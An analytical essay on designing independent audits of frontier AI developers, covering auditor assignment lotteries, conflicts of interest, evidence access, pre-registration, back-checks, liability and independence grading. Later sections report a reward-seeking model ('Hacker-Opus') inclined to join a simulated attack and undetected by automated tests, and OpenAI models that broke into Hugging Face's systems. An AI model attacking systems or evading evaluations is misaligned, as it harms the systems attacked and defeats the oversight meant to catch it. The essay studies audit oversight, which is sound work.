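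The proposal also depends on the government discovering what auditors missed, which the model assumes it always does. With a payment of $1.2 million, an auditor earns more from good tests than from cheap ones only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses. If it discovers 20%, the payment has to exceed $5 million, or the auditor has to face a penalty as well. Catastrophes would be too rare to reveal many misses, so the government would need to repeat some tests itself.

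In the model, the rewards worked less well with ten AI companies than with 50. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to ten made no difference, although the model leaves out competition between them. It also leaves out collusion, and a developer that expects to win an enormous market could offer an auditor more than the government does.

### Three developers and four auditors

Suppose a market has three frontier developers and four qualified auditors, and each auditor can take one developer at a time. If developers choose their auditors, one auditor always has no client, so a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can immediately switch to that one.

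A random draw can assign the auditors in 24 ways. Whatever an auditor reported this year, it has a 75% chance of work next year and a 25% chance of being assigned to any particular developer. A single developer can no longer reward or punish an auditor by giving or withholding future audits.

Suppose, however, that only W and X employ biologists. Half the time, one of them will be the auditor left without a client, so on average only 1.5 of the three developers will get an auditor that can properly judge tests for biological weapons. The other auditors could hire W's and X's biologists as subcontractors, but then the same few people would assess every developer, and the draw would make little difference to that part of the audit.

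Other restrictions reduce the number of possible assignments further. If W's lead auditor recently worked for A, W can't audit A. If C does secret government work, and only Y and Z have the security clearance to examine it, the two restrictions together cut the 24 possible assignments to eight. If, in addition, X audited A last year, W audited B and Y audited C, and the rules forbid an auditor to return the next year, then Y must audit A, X must audit B and Z must audit C. Everyone can work out the result before the draw, and C's audits will alternate between Y and Z for as long as the restrictions last.

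Changing auditors often also wastes time. Suppose each audit lasts 200 working days, and an auditor needs 100 of them to learn a new developer's systems but only 40 if it audited that developer the year before. An auditor that always stays has 160 days a year left for testing after its first year. If the auditor is drawn every year and the same one can be drawn again, the average is 115 days. Drawing every three years, and not allowing an auditor to serve two terms in a row, raises the average to 140.

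Three-year terms therefore recover more than half of the lost testing time, and the auditor stays independent as long as the developer can't end the term early. They don't fix the shortage of cleared staff. If W's and X's staff were also cleared for C's secret work, there would be 18 possible assignments instead of eight, before any ban on returning is applied. A government that wants a real lottery may have to pay for security clearances first.

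## What other rules should AI auditors work under?

Assigning auditors to developers requires a new law and probably more auditors than frontier AI has, so for now most developers will keep choosing and paying their own. Other rules could still make leniency less attractive. Honest reporting is in the auditor's interest when pL ≥ qV. Here q is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, and it stays high while developers choose their auditors. The remaining options are to reduce the client's value to the auditor (V), make a false clean report easier to expose (p), or increase the auditor's loss from exposure (L).

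### Consulting, fees and shares

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, the closest thing AI evaluators have to a professional code. This voluntary standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It bans pay that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence on a developer, and lets them choose their own methods. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, takes fees for some assessments and refuses them for others, and it discloses which in its public reports.

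*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would also bar auditors from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Suppose a firm expects $1 million in profit from auditing a developer and $3 million from advising it, and q is 0.5. An adverse report then costs the firm $2 million on average, compared with $500,000 if it did only the audit. Under such a rule, the auditor could still describe each fault and the evidence that would show the developer had fixed it.

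A firm might get around such a ban through a sister company. The ban also wouldn't cover income that doesn't come from the developer, such as Accenture's fees from other businesses that deploy AI.

Ethics codes for financial auditors typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors avoid depending heavily on one client, but it sets no figure because the industry has so few clients. An auditor that worked equally for all six companies behind the White House pledge would get 17% of its fees from each and exceed either limit. A very large firm could easily stay under both. Andersen would have, even though its Houston office depended on Enron, so a cap should apply to the office or partner in charge as well as the firm. The cap should also count free use of models at list price, or a developer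 could get around it by paying in credits instead of cash.

The two sets of recommendations differ on whether auditors may own shares in the developer they evaluate. AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, bars people from taking part in a developer's evaluation if they or their close relatives directly own shares in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies this rule only to lead auditors and lets other team members take part if they disclose their shares, because excluding every expert who owns shares could leave too few experts. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell at short notice. The paper suggests a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The register should include grants, model credits and shares in rival developers, since an auditor who owns part of a rival may gain from being too harsh.

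### Finding auditors with no ties

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) discusses a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join the developer it assessed or one of that developer's competitors. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the rule would temporarily close off many of the best jobs in the field, and some people would refuse to become auditors as a result. Audit firms could pay staff during the wait, but they would have to charge more for audits.

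The same shortage makes it hard to exclude people who used to work for a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that where a long cooling-off period would rule out too many experts, recent employees could join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how to read the company's training logs, while someone else judged whether the logs supported its safety claims. But the engineer could end up doing the real work while the lead auditor is in charge only on paper. Requiring lead auditors to sign findings in their own names should help, and research on British company audits found better results after a similar rule took effect.

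*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes training academics, including graduate students, as auditors. That would provide more auditors, but many graduate students in machine learning hope to work at a leading developer, so they would need a cooling-off period too.

Some ties between auditors and developers aren't financial. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. A team of such people could be completely honest and still not think of a test that a hospital safety specialist would consider obvious. Adding outsiders to the team addresses this better than a waiting period does.

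Rotating the people on an audit limits friendships with the developer's staff, and evidence from audits of company accounts favours rotating people over changing the whole firm. Small evaluators may not have enough staff to rotate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluator staff who don't work inside the developer could regularly review the findings instead. These reviewers still depend on the same client, so their review protects better against bias from friendship than against bias from fear of losing the fee.

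### A right to evidence

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment research. The developer would have to grant requests for further access unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. Draft EU rules on the Commission's own evaluations come close to this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), they cover model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, its internal state, and every level of access that employees have. A law on private audits could use the same list.

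Developers and auditors will still disagree. If an auditor asks to test an internal model, the developer may offer its own test logs instead. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator make a binding decision on whether the logs are good enough. If the deadline were fixed, the developer would gain by stalling, since a 30-day dispute would use up half of a 60-day audit. The deadline should therefore be extended whenever a dispute begins.

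A right to evidence is also worth little if the evidence doesn't exist or nobody can produce it. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company to answer requests for data about its algorithm. When state auditors asked, the agency didn't provide credible and complete data in time, which hampered the audits.

The auditor should therefore have to report any evidence it couldn't get. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the auditor couldn't assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors count an unjustified refusal against the developer. Similarly, a financial auditor without enough evidence has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. A friendly auditor could avoid reporting any refusals by not asking for awkward evidence. This would be harder if, before the audit began, it had to file a list of the evidence it needed.

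### Registering evaluations before they start

Kalkar and colleagues propose that auditors record a plan before testing, including the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* also favours fixing the measures and pass marks in advance. An auditor that has set a limit of five dangerous answers in 100 can't then raise it to ten after the model gives seven. Auditors could still change the plan if they explained why, and could follow up surprises if they reported those results separately.

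A registered plan doesn't stop opinion shopping, because a developer could commission three well-planned audits and publish only one. To prevent this, a register has to list every outside evaluation a developer commissions, including any it later abandons. A reader who saw one clean report and two entries without reports would know to ask what had happened. To protect launch plans, the register could keep each entry sealed until the model's release, or for a year if the developer never released it.

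Developers could dodge the register by calling early audits "consulting" or by asking for an informal opinion before signing a contract. The duty to register should therefore cover tests by any outsider who shares the results with the developer, and it should bind the outsider as well as the developer. Someone also has to refuse reports on unregistered audits. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only clinical trials that researchers had registered in advance. Large customers and government buyers could likewise accept only AI audits that were registered in advance.

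### Who can edit the report, and who sees all of it

SecureBio sends developers a draft so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers have no right to remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the company can't present the findings out of context. SecureBio has a strong reputation, and a less established evaluator may not be able to insist on these practices unless the law requires them.

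*Frontier AI Auditing* would let the developer correct factual errors and put its objections on record, with arbitration if the two sides disagree about redactions. It recommends giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Kalkar and colleagues go further and would always send it to the body that oversees auditors. An official who can read the unredacted report can check whether a "security" redaction protects security. Illinois officials may be unable to make that check.

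Developers may respond by showing auditors less. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a developer has shared them with an auditor. A law could exempt the auditor's confidential report from public records requests and limit its use in private lawsuits, though that limit would also make it harder for victims to prove their case. The law should also require auditors to put every material finding in writing, since factory auditors sometimes passed on their worst findings orally.

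Employees and uninvited researchers can expose faults that an auditor missed or left out, which raises p. A developer can retaliate by firing an employee, suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account. Participants at a workshop on outside evaluations, described by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), called for legal protection for evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a "safe harbour" against lawsuits and account closures for researchers who test in good faith, report faults responsibly and don't steal or misuse sensitive data. Developers could promise this without waiting for a law. Because an attacker might pose as a researcher, the protection would depend on what the person did, which a court could decide afterwards.

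### Back-checking a model evaluation

Back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same chimney within weeks. Audits of AI models are harder to check this way. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. Two careful teams will therefore rarely get identical results.

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sends a model 1,000 malicious requests, once each, and reports 20 dangerous answers, or 2%. After the auditor files its results, an oversight body picks 400 of the requests at random, and a second team repeats them with the same model version, software and settings. If the auditor's figure is right, the second team should get about eight dangerous answers. Chance variation in both sets of tests gives a standard deviation of about 3.3, so any count from two to 14 would be unsurprising.

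Suppose the second team gets 24, or 6%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 back-checks, so something else probably differed. To find out what, new graders mark the auditor's 1,000 saved answers without seeing the auditor's verdicts. These answers are fixed, so the model's randomness can't affect this comparison.

| What the new graders find | Most likely explanation |
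|---|---|
| About 20 dangerous answers | The auditor graded properly, but the model, its protections or the set-up differed between the two tests |
| About 60, with many mistakes in both directions | Careless grading |
| About 60, with nearly all the mistakes in the developer's favour | A poor grading rule, or leniency |

A distracted grader would probably flag some harmless answers too, since most of the answers are harmless, so mistakes that nearly all help the developer need another explanation. The explanation may be innocent. For example, the auditor's software may have counted an answer as dangerous only when it contained complete instructions. Investigators should check whether the auditor used the same rule for other developers, and for work where no client could reward the auditor. Duflo and colleagues made a similar comparison within audit firms. Results just below a limit the developer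 had promised to meet would be another warning sign.

A single back-check can't detect mild leniency. If the second team had found 13 dangerous answers, chance could easily have explained the excess. Chance would be a very poor explanation if ten back-checks of the same auditor each found a similar excess, so the oversight body should keep a running record for each auditor.

Rare faults are harder to catch. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, a team that repeats the test 400 times will miss the failure about two-thirds of the time. The second team also needs the same access as the auditor, and the developer has to keep the exact version of the model available. The developer may resist doing this if that version lacks safety restrictions.

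### Testing auditors on known faults

Forensic laboratories test their staff using samples with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators, with some test cases hidden in ordinary work so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested. An auditor that catches 80% of planted faults on average has only about a 3% chance of catching five or fewer out of ten, so even a short test can expose a weak auditor.

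A model like Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that Charnock and colleagues mention, could be a suitable test case. It was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment. An oversight body could give such a model to several auditors, under tight security, and see which ones notice the problem.

Inspectors would struggle to pass off an entire fake frontier audit as real when an auditor spends months in the developer's offices. They could more easily hide a doctored log or a few altered transcripts among genuine ones. Auditors might also learn which faults inspectors tend to plant and look mainly for those.

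Auditors also need to keep some things secret from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that readers can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks privacy from the company. SecureBio keeps some of its tests entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the shared tests. A much better score on the shared tests would suggest that the developer had trained the model on them.

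### Inspections and reviews after an incident

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit inspector modelled on the PCAOB, whose inspections have a fairly good record in company accounting. The inspector could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and a government would approve its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint them, so that no single industry or country controlled it.

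Kalkar and colleagues suggest inspecting a random selection of evaluations, along with those that have the highest stakes and any that attract credible complaints. Auditors would have to redo poorly supported work at their own expense, and those who failed repeatedly could not take on new assignments. Only six developers are under the White House pledge, so an inspector could check part of every audit. But the inspector would have to hire from the same small pool as the auditors and developers.

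An inspector would also need standards to enforce. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance for outside evaluators. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and frontier audits depend heavily on both. An inspector could enforce basic record-keeping now and add requirements as test methods improve.

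After a serious incident, the inspector should also reopen earlier audits of the system involved. The inspector should agree the terms in advance, as an investigation at OpenAI shows. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They were supposed to have two days on site, which OpenAI extended to six. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

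Reviewers who know that an accident happened may overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. An inspector could reduce this bias by giving them several audit files without saying which one came before an accident. If the auditor missed a fault, reviewers would have to ask whether a competent team with the same access and methods would have found it, because missing it wouldn't prove that the auditor had done bad work.

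### Lawsuits, fines and lost licences

In the worked example for the honesty condition, the expected loss from a 2% chance of losing $50 million, mostly through lawsuits, is $2 million too low to make honesty the more profitable choice. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the auditor fell below the standard of a competent auditor and that this caused the harm. The profession has not yet agreed on that standard, and courts often limit which outsiders can sue over an audit report.

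A regulator can fine an auditor for a false clean report before anyone gets hurt. If back-checks exposed 40% of these reports, a $5 million fine would add $2 million to the expected cost of leniency, enough to close the gap. The fine is a tenth of the loss from a lawsuit but adds twice as much to the expected cost, because the auditor is much more likely to pay it.

An auditor that loses its licence could lose all its future AI work. This threat is less believable when only a few firms are qualified, as in accounting after Andersen's collapse. Regulators can more credibly threaten to suspend the responsible partner or temporarily bar the firm from taking on new frontier clients.

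Opponents of heavy liability reply that it would drive auditors away, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose an audit earns a profit of $100,000 but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200 million claim. The expected cost is $200,000, so a firm that could pay such a claim should turn the job down. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may avoid the highest-risk systems, where an independent check is worth most. Auditors that stay may protect themselves by filling their reports with warnings that tests can't rule anything out, leaving the public with very little information.

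How strict an auditor is depends partly on who can sue it. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer could sue over an adverse report, and a reason to be strict if accident victims could sue over a clean one. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a narrow safe harbour for auditors who follow best practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible. By contrast, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would let people sue licensed verifiers only for wilful misconduct. That would protect honest auditors from angry developers, but it would also protect auditors that skipped a basic check out of laziness or had become biased towards the client without noticing.

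A better compromise would protect auditors from developers' lawsuits over good-faith findings, cap damages for ordinary carelessness at a multiple of the audit fee, and remove the cap for reckless or knowingly false reports. To discourage uninformative reports, the law could require a separate conclusion on each safety claim and accept "not enough evidence" only if the auditor listed what was missing. The cap would still leave victims of a careless audit with less than they lost, so the developer should remain liable for the rest.

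### Grading independence instead of declaring it

An auditor usually declares that it is independent, and readers have to accept or reject this claim as a whole. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* instead proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, whether its AI tools share parts with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

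Shared parts matter because auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves. If an AI system and an AI auditor each miss a fault with probability m, and ρ measures how strongly their mistakes coincide, the chance that both miss it is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20%, both miss the fault 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), 12% of the time if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1. In the last case the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors that use the same model doesn't solve the problem, because the mistakes of n such auditors average out only as well as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) auditors with unrelated mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 auditors with unrelated mistakes, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

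An AI agent's own account of what it did scores 0 for evidence, and logs that the agent's provider controls score 1. A score of 2 requires records that nobody can alter undetected, for example because an outsider holds a digital fingerprint of them. A score of 3 requires records from secure hardware that prevents anyone from fabricating them.

If a developer pays an outside firm (2), and the firm's human staff redo the important checks (3) but rely on the developer's own logs (1), the audit gets a 1, the lowest of the three scores. Changing who pays would not change that grade, but giving an outsider a fingerprint of the logs would raise it to a 2, the highest grade possible when the client pays. The system therefore directs attention to the weakest part of an audit, which isn't always the payment arrangement.

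In the proposal's model, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The model assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first's and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The result illustrates how the three weaknesses can combine, but it doesn't measure any real audit.

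Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also hides differences, because an audit graded 3, 3 and 0 gets the same result as one with three zeros. Reports should therefore publish all three grades, and someone other than the auditor should assign them. High grades don't mean that the auditor examined enough. A genuine log can cover only half of what happened, so the proposal requires auditors to state the scope of each important record separately.

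The scale also works poorly for an evaluator like METR, which takes no money from developers but has no enforceable right of access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) pays more attention to that kind of dependence. It treats independence as a feature of the whole arrangement and examines who controls the computers and models, how long access lasts, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the work. For Kenya's part in an international exercise that tested AI agents, it found no public information on how long Kenya's access would last or whether Kenya could renew it.
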